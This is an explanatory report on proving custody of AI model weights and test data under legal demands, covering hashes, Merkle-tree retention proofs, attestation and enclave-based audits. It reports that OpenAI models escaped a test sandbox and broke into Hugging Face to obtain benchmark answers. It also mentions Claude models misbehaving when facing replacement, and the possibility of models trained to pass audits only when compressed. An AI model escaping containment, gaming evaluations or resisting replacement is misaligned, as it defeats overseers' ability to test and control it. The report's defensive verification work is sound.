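# Verifiable custody of AI model weights and evaluation data under compelled disclosure

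## What custody means, and who can force disclosure

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often trillions of them, and anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. Custody of the weights means control over where that file is stored, who can read it and whether it survives. Custody is verifiable when the developer can convince an outsider (a registry of models, an auditor, an inspector under a treaty) that it holds a particular model, that nobody has altered it and that no copy has left, preferably without showing the outsider the file. Courts, regulators and governments can compel disclosure by ordering a company to open or hand over information. This creates a conflict for the developer, which may want to withhold the file it has proved it holds. The same conflict arises over evaluation data, the material developers use to test their models.

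### The weight file

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 for anyone to download, shows how large a model's weights can be. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the weights are in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits (half a byte) per weight and adds a one-byte scale factor for every block of 32. The four-bit values take up 1.4 terabytes, and the scale factors bring the total close to 1.5. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

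Suppose a developer called Larkfield has one model, whose weights fill 2 terabytes. The file fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes and leaves the original unchanged, so nobody at Larkfield finds anything missing.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for government approval of frontier models, says that access to the weights is functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a more careful claim by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, that in some but not all cases the weights would let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. The RAND claim seems right, because the weights are useless without chips and software that fits the model's architecture. But those are modest obstacles for a company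 or a state. Dell's listing for Kimi K3, for example, names an Nvidia-based server as a compatible machine, which is expensive but nothing like a training cluster.

The developer also can't supervise what someone does with a copy of the weights. NYU cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once someone else has the weights. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes far less skill and computing power than training one, according to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency.

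Unlike most of a developer's secrets, model weights are a single object. The know-how behind training is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can be conveyed in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains. A custodian can fingerprint a 2-terabyte file of weights and store it in a vault, which is impossible with a conversation, and a court or government can name the file in an order.

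### Evaluation data

Evaluation data consists of a test's questions and answer keys, transcripts of what the model did, and its scores. Questions and answer keys lose their value when they leak, because a model that was trained on them can answer from memory. An auditor can then learn very little about the model's ability from its score.

Sometimes the model being tested tries to obtain the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, the benchmark used in the test, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

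Other test material is dangerous to disclose even if disclosure wouldn't spoil a test. For the evaluation, OpenAI had made those models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and on their way out they exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. A full transcript of a run like that could serve as instructions for an attack. Tests of knowledge about biological or chemical weapons have a similar problem, since a correct answer may be too dangerous to circulate. So a developer can have a legitimate safety reason to resist disclosing its test records, but it may also want to hide embarrassing results in the same records.

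### Four claims a custodian may have to prove

"We have custody of the model" bundles together four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence at all for another.

*Identity* is the claim that the file in front of the inspector is the file in the registry. The inspector can check this with a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Larkfield lodges its 64 characters when it registers the model. A year later, the inspector has a trusted machine run the function over the 2 terabytes and compares the results. A match is very good evidence that the files are the same. The test may be too strict for some purposes, because if Larkfield rounds its weights to a more compact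 format or trains for one more step, the new model may behave almost identically but will have a completely different hash. The inspector can therefore tell almost nothing from a mismatch about how far the model has changed.

A digital signature links a hash to the party that vouches for it. The signer keeps a private key, which is needed to make a valid signature, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check it. If Larkfield signs its registry entry, it will have trouble disowning the entry later.

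A commitment fixes a secret so that its owner can't accidentally reveal it early or swap it afterwards. A plain hash is nearly enough for the weights, because nobody can guess a 2-terabyte file. But a short answer key can be guessed. Ten multiple-choice questions with four options each have 4¹⁰ possible keys, about a million, so an outsider could quickly hash them all and see which one matches. Larkfield therefore joins the key *m* to a long random string *r*, publishes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function, and keeps *r* and *m* secret until the test is over. It then reveals both, and anyone can recompute *c*.

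*Retention* is the claim that Larkfield still has the file. The registered hash can't prove this, because Larkfield could delete the weights, keep only the 64-character hash and present it every year. The inspector has to ask each time for something new that only a holder of the whole file can supply. Proofs of retrievability do this with random challenges, without transferring the 2-terabyte file. Retention matters when somebody may need the model later, as evidence in a lawsuit or to repeat a disputed test, and a developer with an embarrassing model has a motive to delete it.

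*Exclusivity* is the claim that no copy exists anywhere outside declared places. Calculations on Larkfield's own copy can't test this claim, because the hash, the signature and the answers to challenges are the same whether there is one copy or fifty. Larkfield can only offer evidence about how a copy could have got out, such as who had access, what left the network and how well its defences would hold against a spy.

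For the industry as a whole, there is little such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and a state that stole them would have little reason to announce it. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five security levels on RAND's scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, neither company could give a treaty inspector much assurance that a determined state had no copy of its weights.

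*Use* is the claim that the registered file is the one being run, either in the auditor's test or in the service customers now use. Larkfield could keep the registered file in a vault and run a different one. To rule that out, the inspector needs evidence from inside the computer while it runs, and Larkfield owns the computer.

One answer is a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and, by design, from the machine's owner. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption can protect weights on a disk or in transit, but the chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, and the environment is meant to protect them during that time. Attestation then lets an outsider learn what is inside. The hardware hashes the code or file it has loaded and signs the hash along with a fresh random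 number from the inspector, so that Larkfield cannot replay an old answer. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the hash against the registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using attestation throughout a model's life, with protected hardware comparing the hash of the weights at training, evaluation and deployment, and estimates that this is one to four years away.

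Gekker and colleagues note that the field still lacks a common standard for attestation across different makers' chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment, has been broken repeatedly. Ansari sees a substantial though narrowing gap between the protections commercial clouds use today and those that would withstand a state that has physical possession of the chips.

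Attestation also depends on the security of the signatures it uses. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether they include any signature schemes. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys on which a chip's other checks depend. These may be hard or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Nvidia's H100, a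 widely used AI chip, has such keys fused into it at manufacture. This suggests that a registry relying on AI chips with a weak signature scheme might have to wait for new chips.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would remove the need to trust the chip. Larkfield could prove that the weights behind its registered commitment produced a particular answer to a particular test question, and the auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists such proofs alongside protected hardware as methods for confidential audits. However, they require a lot of computation because they have to account for all the arithmetic the model performs. They are too inefficient for checking a large training run, according to earlier work by Yonadav Shavit that Ansari cites.

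### Who can demand what

Larkfield may want to prove a file's identity to the same people it wants to keep from seeing the file. A regulator, for example, can ask for that proof this year and for the file itself next year.

An opponent in a lawsuit can seek disclosure through the court. In US federal cases, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side ask to inspect, copy, test or sample documents and electronic data in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". A judge settles disputes over relevance and burden. The opponent may be a competitor, so courts often issue protective orders that limit who sees the material.

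A regulator's powers come from its statute, which usually grants a right to written information and sometimes a right to examine the system itself. So far, much of this oversight depends on trusting developers. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

A national executive has more ways to apply pressure. It can invoke emergency or defence powers, and if it is a large customer, it can also press Larkfield without going to court. A foreign state has power over Larkfield's assets and staff on its own territory, including anyone who knows passwords, and may be able to obtain material held elsewhere through a supplier. A European developer, for example, could face a US demand through its cloud provider. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with valid legal process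 can require cloud and communications providers under US jurisdiction to produce customer data they control, whichever country the servers are in.

What they ask for comes in four kinds, with very different effects on custody.

| Demand | What the other side gets | Effect on Larkfield's custody |
|---|---|---|
| A description | Written answers, documents, hashes, test results | None, though the other side mostly has to take Larkfield's word |
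| Supervised inspection | A look at the file or the running model, under agreed conditions | Exclusivity survives if nothing leaves the room |
| A copy | The weights or the test set | Exclusivity now depends on the recipient's security too |
| A key | The secret that decrypts a file | Every encrypted copy under that key becomes readable to whoever has both |

Litigants tend to press for inspection or a copy, since their experts want to run their own analysis. Regulators tend to start with descriptions, which are easy to provide but weak evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates self-reported evaluations as feasible almost at once but as providing very little confidence on their own. Inspection provides better evidence, and Ansari counts on-site inspection among the few verification methods that are ready now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot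 be continuous. A demand for an encryption key is the most likely to look small, since the key may be only 32 bytes long, but it gives a government that has already seized the encrypted drive access to all 2 terabytes on it.

### Legal and technical protection

Larkfield can use legal protection to limit what others may demand and technical protection to limit what anyone can deliver. Under the law, it can argue that the weights are irrelevant to the case, that producing them would be disproportionate to the stakes, that they are a trade secret that only outside experts should see, or that an agency has exceeded its statutory authority. On the technical side, if the weights exist in readable form only inside protected chips, and the software has no function for exporting them, an employee cannot produce a readable copy even under a court order.

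Legal protection is strong against a plaintiff in California, useless against a thief, and may be weak against a foreign government that has taken over the data centre. Technical protection works the same way against all three. Gekker and colleagues note that protected hardware lets a developer run a closed model on machines it does not own while keeping control of the weights. It seems to follow that the isolation that keeps out a cloud company's administrators would also keep out an official who seizes the company's building, at least until someone physically takes the chips apart.

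A judge can still ask why Larkfield is unable to comply. American courts generally accept a genuine inability as a defence to contempt, but are much less receptive when the party caused it. A company that destroys data it had a duty to preserve for a lawsuit also risks sanctions. A court would probably view a design more favourably if Larkfield had adopted it years ago to protect against spies than if it had adopted it the week after the complaint arrived. And if Larkfield's engineers could write an export function in a few days, a court might well decide that the weights were already within its control. These are inferences from general rules of evidence rather than from any ruling about model weights.

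Proving custody weakens some legal defences against disclosure. A developer that answers a retention challenge every month would struggle to convince a judge that it no longer has the model, and a public registry entry identifies the exact file for the plaintiff's lawyers to request.

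## Registering a model file and proving it is still held

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and every model deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when facing replacement with no other recourse, some users value particular old models, researchers may want to study them, and, most speculatively, the models might have interests of their own. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments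 for Claude Opus 3*.

Nobody outside the company can currently tell whether it is keeping the promise. Under a 2026 proposal, a developer would register a fingerprint of each model when it archives the weights, then regularly publish a short proof that it still has the file. The proposal estimates that storage would cost about $10,000 over thirty years, well under 0.1% of the cost of training, and notes that the cryptography already exists. The file never leaves the developer, so the scheme creates no new copies that could be stolen.

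The idea is mostly sound and needs few resources. But it is harder than the proposal suggests to produce a proof that anyone can check and that reveals nothing about the weights, because the usual methods assume that a file's owner and its keeper are different parties.

### Registering the file

A model usually consists of many files: the weights in several pieces, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) is an existing way to fingerprint the whole set. The Open Source Security Foundation published it in June 2025 with engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. OMS uses a separate file that lists the hash of every file in the model and contains one digital signature over the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The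 signer can use a company certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, a public service that ties a signature to an online identity so the signer has no long-lived key to protect.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, argues in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that one signed list of files is better than a separate signature on each file, because separate signatures can become inconsistent and whoever checks them has to collect them all. For extremely large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions separately. It also recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release.

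OMS suits people who download a model, since they can hash their copy and compare the result with the signed hashes. Nobody downloads Larkfield's closed model, so an outsider who reads its signed list learns only that Larkfield vouches for certain hashes.

A Merkle tree lets the outsider check a piece of the file against a single registered hash. Larkfield cuts its 2-terabyte file into 500,000 blocks of 4 megabytes and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains. Larkfield registers this 32-byte hash, called the root.

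Suppose an inspector asks for block 137,204. Larkfield sends the 4-megabyte block and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The tree has 19 levels because the file has more than 2¹⁸ (262,144) blocks but no more than 2¹⁹ (524,288). Each hash is 32 bytes, so the 19 hashes total 608 bytes. The inspector hashes the block, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the last hash equals the registered root, the block belongs to the registered file. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, uses the same construction. The model's owner puts the root of a checkpoint on a public blockchain and stores the checkpoint elsewhere. OVIG hashes each block together with its position, so nobody can pass off one block as another.

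The inspector also needs to know that nobody has replaced the root since Larkfield registered it. An append-only public log provides this assurance through another Merkle tree, whose leaves are the registry's entries. The operator publishes a new root for the log as it grows, and anyone who saved an old one can demand proof that the new tree contains all the old entries unchanged. In a log of a million entries, proving that one is included takes about 20 hashes. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose fraudulent website certificates, and Sigstore runs one for software signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full version of its model-signing tool, so Larkfield could log a signature today. A dishonest operator might show different trees to different people, so several outsiders should save the log's roots and compare them.

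### Challenging the holder

The simplest test of retention uses a hash with a secret key. Before handing over a file, its owner picks a key, computes the keyed hash and stores both. Later the owner reveals the key and asks the keeper for the hash, which the keeper can't compute without the file. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, rejected this method for large archives because the keeper has to read the whole file every time and the owner has to prepare a new answer for every test. Reading the file is hardly a problem for one model, since a fast storage system could read 2 terabytes in about 17 minutes. Preparing the answers is a bigger obstacle, since someone other than Larkfield would have to do it and would need access to the weights.

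Juels and Kaliski introduced proofs of retrievability as an alternative. In their main scheme, a customer prepares a file for an archive it doesn't fully trust:

1. The customer adds redundancy with an error-correcting code, so that the file is recoverable even if some blocks disappear.
2. The customer encrypts each block separately.
3. The customer adds sentinels, which are random-looking check blocks generated from a secret key.
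4. The customer shuffles all the blocks into a secret order, sends them to the archive and keeps the key.
5. To test the archive, the customer names the positions of some unused sentinels. The archive returns those blocks, and the customer regenerates them from the key and compares.

The archive can't tell sentinels from data, so if it deletes a fifth of the file, it loses about a fifth of the sentinels. Each sentinel in a challenge then has about a one in five chance of exposing the deletion, and a few hundred make detection nearly certain. If the archive corrupts only three bits, the customer probably won't notice, but the error-correcting code can repair the damage. Juels and Kaliski give 15% as a typical increase in file size, which would turn Larkfield's 2 terabytes into 2.3. The main drawback is that each sentinel works only once, so with *s* sentinels and *q* per challenge, the customer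 runs out after *s*/*q* challenges.

Juels and Kaliski define security in terms of whether the customer can get the file back. Roughly, a scheme is a (ρ, λ)-valid proof of retrievability if a cheater has at most probability ρ of setting up an archive that passes challenges with probability λ or more, but from which the customer can't reliably recover the file. The definition assumes that the archive treats challenges and recovery requests alike. As they acknowledge, a real archive could pass every challenge and then refuse to release the file.

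In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) proposed challenges on the data itself. The customer attaches a short tag to every block, and the archive answers a challenge by combining the chosen blocks and their tags into one small proof. The customer can issue any number of challenges.

The probability of catching a loss is easy to work out. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing, a randomly chosen block is present with probability 1 − *f*, so *c* independent choices all miss the gap with probability (1 − *f*)^*c*. The chance of detection is therefore

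P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*.

If 1% of the blocks are missing, 300 challenges have about a 95% chance of detecting the loss, and 460 have a 99% chance. These chances don't depend on the file's size, so 460 challenges are enough for 2 terabytes or 200. But if Larkfield is missing only one of its 500,000 blocks, 460 challenges have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting it.

Error correction closes most of this gap. If the encoded file survives any loss of up to 10%, Larkfield has to lose more than that before the model can't be recovered, and 460 challenges would miss such a loss about once in 10²¹ tries. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of the work by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, reports experiments in which adding error correction improved the guarantee by eight orders of magnitude.

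In *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, Shacham and Waters pointed out that Ateniese and colleagues had not rigorously shown that a customer could recover the file from an archive that passed the checks. They also described an attack that let a cheating archive pass almost 9% of the time in a system very similar to the faster version of Ateniese and colleagues' scheme. Shacham and Waters's replacement has a full proof and is simple enough to write out.

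Treat each block as a number *mᵢ*, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. The customer has a secret number α and a secret key that generates a random-looking number *tᵢ* for each position. The tag for a block is

σᵢ = *tᵢ* + α*mᵢ*.

For a challenge, the customer picks some positions and a random multiplier νᵢ for each. The archive returns two sums over those positions, μ = Σνᵢ*mᵢ* and σ = Σνᵢσᵢ. The customer then checks whether

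σ = αμ + Σνᵢ*tᵢ*.

Substituting the first formula shows that an honest answer passes. An archive that has lost a block and guesses μ can't produce the matching σ, because it doesn't know α. Shacham and Waters also have a version with a public key, which anyone can use to check the answers. Its query is 20 bytes and its response is 40 bytes at a security level that was normal in 2008. Both would need to be somewhat longer in a modern version.

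### When the owner is also the keeper

All of these schemes protect a customer from a storage company, but Larkfield both owns and stores the weights. If it plants the sentinels, it knows where they are and can delete everything else. If it makes the tags, it knows α, so it can choose any μ and compute a σ that passes without having the file.

An independent auditor would therefore have to create the tags with its own secret key, which requires reading all the weights once. It could do this at Larkfield's premises, on a machine with no network connection. This seems feasible, but it is more burdensome than having a developer post its own proofs.

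Merkle trees avoid the problem because they involve no secret. Larkfield can build the tree itself and still be unable to answer a challenge on a block it has deleted. However, every answer includes the challenged blocks. A challenge on 460 blocks of 4 megabytes gives the verifier 1.84 gigabytes of weights, and after ten years of monthly challenges the verifier would have about a tenth of the model.

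Smaller blocks greatly reduce how much of the file each challenge reveals. With 4-kilobyte blocks, each answer needs 29 hashes per block, but a challenge reveals only 1.84 megabytes. Thirty years of monthly challenges would disclose about 0.03% of the file. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could probably be allowed to see that much, but Larkfield's lawyers might still object to publishing it.

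Shacham and Waters's scheme combines blocks into sums, but *Privacy-Preserving Public Auditing for Secure Cloud Storage*, by Wang, Chow and colleagues, shows that an auditor can recover the blocks by requesting enough different sums. Suppose the auditor asks for *m₁* + *m₂* and gets 12, then asks for *m₁* + 2*m₂* and gets 17. The second block must be 5 and the first 7. In general, *c* different challenges on the same *c* blocks give enough equations to solve for all of them.

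The remedy is for the keeper to add a fresh random number to each sum and send a value that lets the auditor check the masked answer. The auditor then never collects enough equations to solve for the contents. The auditor could still test a guess about them, and *On the Security of A Remote Cloud Storage Integrity Checking Protocol* (2019) lists resistance to such guessing as an extra goal for the zero-knowledge version. Such guessing is a risk for short answer keys but not for the weights.

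Another option is to encrypt the weights first and build the Merkle tree over the encrypted file. Larkfield can then show blocks freely, since they are unreadable without the key, but to retain the weights it must also keep the key. Juels and Kaliski describe a method for this by Shah and colleagues, in which an auditor checks that the keeper has the encrypted file and knows a decryption key it committed to earlier.

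A zero-knowledge proof could let Larkfield prove, without showing any blocks, that it knows blocks at positions it didn't choose and that they lead to the registered root. The proving time no longer looks prohibitive. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that one part of such a proof takes 2.8 microseconds per step of BLAKE3, a fast hash function. Hashing 460 blocks of 4 megabytes takes about 30 million steps, so this part would take roughly a minute and a half. That is a lower bound on the total, because it leaves out the rest of the proof and Sable is not zero-knowledge. But even if the total were a hundred times longer, Larkfield could still produce a proof once a month.

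### Objections to the proposal

A retention proof shows only that the developer can produce the registered file, whatever that file contains. A developer could register and retain a file of zeros. It could also register a file of random-looking numbers generated from a 32-byte seed, then pass every challenge while storing little more than the seed.

Under the proposal, an independent auditor should connect the fingerprint to a real model, for example by testing the registered file inside protected hardware. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a similar use of commitments, in which a company commits to its private model during an audit and later proves that its answers to customers come from the same model. The best time for Larkfield to register is at launch, when auditors are already looking at the model and Larkfield has less reason to substitute another file.

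Old conversations could provide some evidence for models that are already retired. Sable can prove that committed weights produced a particular reply, and took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to do so for 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) with a 32-billion-parameter model. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg discusses, hides the weights and has worked on a 400-billion-parameter model. A developer might use something like it to show that an archived file gives the replies customers saved years earlier. The match wouldn't be perfect, because both systems replace a model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. In one test, Sable's version picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions.

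The scheme also doesn't show whether other copies exist. Bohli and Karame note that researchers have extended storage proofs to check that a provider holds additional replicas, but this establishes a minimum number of copies, and a treaty inspector wants a maximum. A proof doesn't show where the file is either, since Larkfield could delete its own copy and fetch the challenged blocks from a partner. These limits matter little for Anthropic's promise, which is about keeping models in existence. Preserving weights conflicts with limiting copies, because a company that wants its weights to survive a fire should keep backups in several places, and each backup gives a thief another target.

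The most awkward objection for the developer is that a public record shows litigants and governments what exists. For Anthropic's released models, this reveals little new, because the company has already said it keeps them. But its promise also covers models in significant internal use, and a separate public entry for each would reveal how many there are and when Anthropic archived them. Larkfield could avoid this by putting the roots of all its models into one larger tree, adding dummy entries, and publishing only the top hash. It could later open one entry for an auditor without exposing the rest.

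That would hide the list from the public, but probably not from a court, since a litigant can ask Larkfield to state under oath which models it has. The record may also help Larkfield. Companies often have a legal duty to preserve evidence, and a series of dated proofs would support Larkfield's claim that it did. These are inferences from general legal rules, as courts have not yet ruled on retention proofs for model weights.

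A company can prove for years that it still holds a model and then delete it or go bankrupt, so even a perfect record doesn't guarantee that the model will exist next month. Anthropic's minimum commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic does. A regulator that needs a model to outlive its developer would have to require a copy elsewhere, which would create another place to steal it from.

### What registries ask for

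Some proposals for international agreements would record the identity of the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses registries at the data-centre level and logging on individual chips. In the on-chip version, each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of its memory, which contains one part of the model. It stores a short hash of that part, or sends the full weights to outside storage, ideally with the chip's signature. This could be ready in an estimated one to five years.

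These logs would also make it harder to register a fake file. An inspector could compare the snapshots with the developer's record of its training run and rerun parts of the training to see whether they lead to the logged weights. A file of zeros would fail this check immediately. However, the developer would have to give its training record to a data centre that both sides trust.

Registration duties in force are much less specific, and those in the EU and China essentially require descriptions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and keep technical documentation on matters such as architecture, parameter count and training. China requires providers of many public-facing algorithms to file a self-assessment and details of the service and type of algorithm.

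The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Its documentation form asks for evidence of a model's authenticity where available, such as a secure hash if the developer distributes the files or a web address if it offers the model as a service. A registered hash would add the most for closed models, since anyone can already hash the files of an open one. Asking closed developers for a Merkle root as well as a web address would be a small change and wouldn't require them to hand over any weights.

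### Signatures that must last decades

If Anthropic keeps its promise, someone may need to check a registry entry in the 2050s. In their December 2026 statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had found are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Such a weakness in a signature scheme would affect signatures from 2025 as much as new ones. The statement doesn't mention hash functions. The companies are bringing forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

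A broken signature scheme would cast doubt on who registered a hash, though an inspector could still match a file to it. An outsider could forge an entry in Larkfield's name, and Larkfield could disown a genuine entry by claiming it was forged.

The operator of an append-only log can protect every earlier entry against later forgery by signing the log's current root once with a post-quantum scheme. If forgery becomes possible in 2030, an entry that can be shown to have been in the log in 2027 is still good evidence. The operator has to sign the root before anyone can forge the old signatures, and since the companies have kept the details secret, it would be sensible not to wait. OMS lets signers choose their key system, which should make the change easier for developers too.

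Not every post-quantum scheme is safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production systems were affected. SLH-DSA looks like a good choice for a registry because it is a NIST standard and relies only on hash functions, which the Merkle tree already uses. Its signatures are several kilobytes or more, but that hardly matters when there is only one per model.

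The public-key version of Shacham and Waters' retention proof relies on a mathematical problem related to Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which a large quantum computer could solve. Larkfield could then work out the auditor's secret from the public key, delete the weights and keep passing the auditor's checks. To switch to a different scheme, the auditor would have to read the whole file again and make new tags. Challenges on a Merkle tree depend only on the hash function, so they seem the safer choice for an archive meant to last thirty years. Larkfield could also make one more pass over the file and register a second root, using a hash function of a different design.

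## Auditing a secret model inside protected hardware

A retention proof doesn't show whether the registered file is dangerous, mediocre or even a model. To find out, somebody has to run it on a test. If the auditor runs the test, the auditor needs the weights, but if Larkfield runs it, the auditor has to trust the score Larkfield reports. To avoid both problems, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer and the auditor each send their secrets, encrypted, to a trusted execution environment on a third party's computer. The environment then runs the test and signs the result.

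Auditing inside protected hardware is probably the most practical way to test a closed model without copying it, and newer chips have removed most of the overhead. But a signed score can still mislead people if the developer picked the test or somebody forged the signature.

### From upload to signed score

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's version of this hardware, which Amazon calls an enclave. An audit has five steps:

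1. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a pair of keys, of which the private one never leaves it. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and hashes of the firmware and software.
2. Larkfield checks the signature against the hardware maker's key, and the hashes against the public image, which anyone can rebuild. If they match, only this enclave, running known software, can read what Larkfield encrypts for it.
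3. Larkfield uploads its encrypted model. The auditor makes the same checks and uploads its encrypted test code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that stops hostile code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
5. The test produces one overall result. The hardware signs a statement linking this result to the hashes of the model and the test. The enclave posts the statement to a public log and shuts down.

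Customers can later check that the audited model is the one answering them. Larkfield runs its service in another enclave, which fetches the audit statement from the log, hashes the weights that Larkfield loads and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

The pseudocode in the appendix of *Attestable Audits* omits the score from the data that the hardware signs. This looks like a slip, since the main text includes the score. But if someone implemented the pseudocode as written, the computer's owner could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

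Larkfield may worry that the auditor's secret test code will leak the weights. Limiting the output to one score mostly prevents this. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries less than 9 bits of information, while the weights take up 16 trillion bits. Full transcripts would be riskier for both sides. Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that a model in protected hardware can still reveal secret inputs through its outputs, so transcripts could also expose the auditor's questions.

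### What it costs

The prototype's enclaves had no GPUs, so Schnabl and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, rounded to four bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (articles to summarize) and ToxicChat (user messages, some written to provoke toxic replies). They then repeated the tests on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and on a GPU with the 16-bit version of the model.

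| | Enclave, 4-bit model | No enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that an audit in an enclave costs 21.7 times as much as one on a GPU, but the prices they list work out to 48 times. The 21.7 figure is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave only doubled the price, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. Most of the remaining increase came from not using a GPU.

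GPUs with built-in protection have since made this overhead small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four Nvidia B200 GPUs and about 3% on eight. Badly configured software lost 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. Attestation adds little time. In *EnclaveX* (2026), producing and checking the signed statement took about 1.2 seconds on a machine with an H200, an older Nvidia GPU.

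In April 2026, Ansari judged that attesting a safety evaluation still needed research and development, with the lack of support for multiple GPUs as the main limitation. The eight-GPU results remove that limitation for models that fit on one machine. Larkfield's model doesn't fit, because its weights take up 2 terabytes and eight B200s, with about 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, hold 1.46 terabytes. Larkfield could spread the model over several machines, which Asad and Grunseid didn't test, or compress it.

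*Attestable Audits* includes an optional compression step, in which an enclave rounds the weights to a smaller format and signs the hashes of both versions to prove that the small model came from the large one. The auditor then tests the small model, while customers may be using the large one. This seems to matter little for average scores, since rounding to four bits instead of eight lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.5% to 56.2% among readable answers. But a regulator who asks whether a model can help build a weapon cares about the hardest tasks, where rounding could determine whether the model succeeds. A developer could also try to train a model that behaves well only when rounded. The simplest fix is to require the audited file and the served file to have the same hash, even if the developer then has to serve the compressed version.

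### What a hash leaves out

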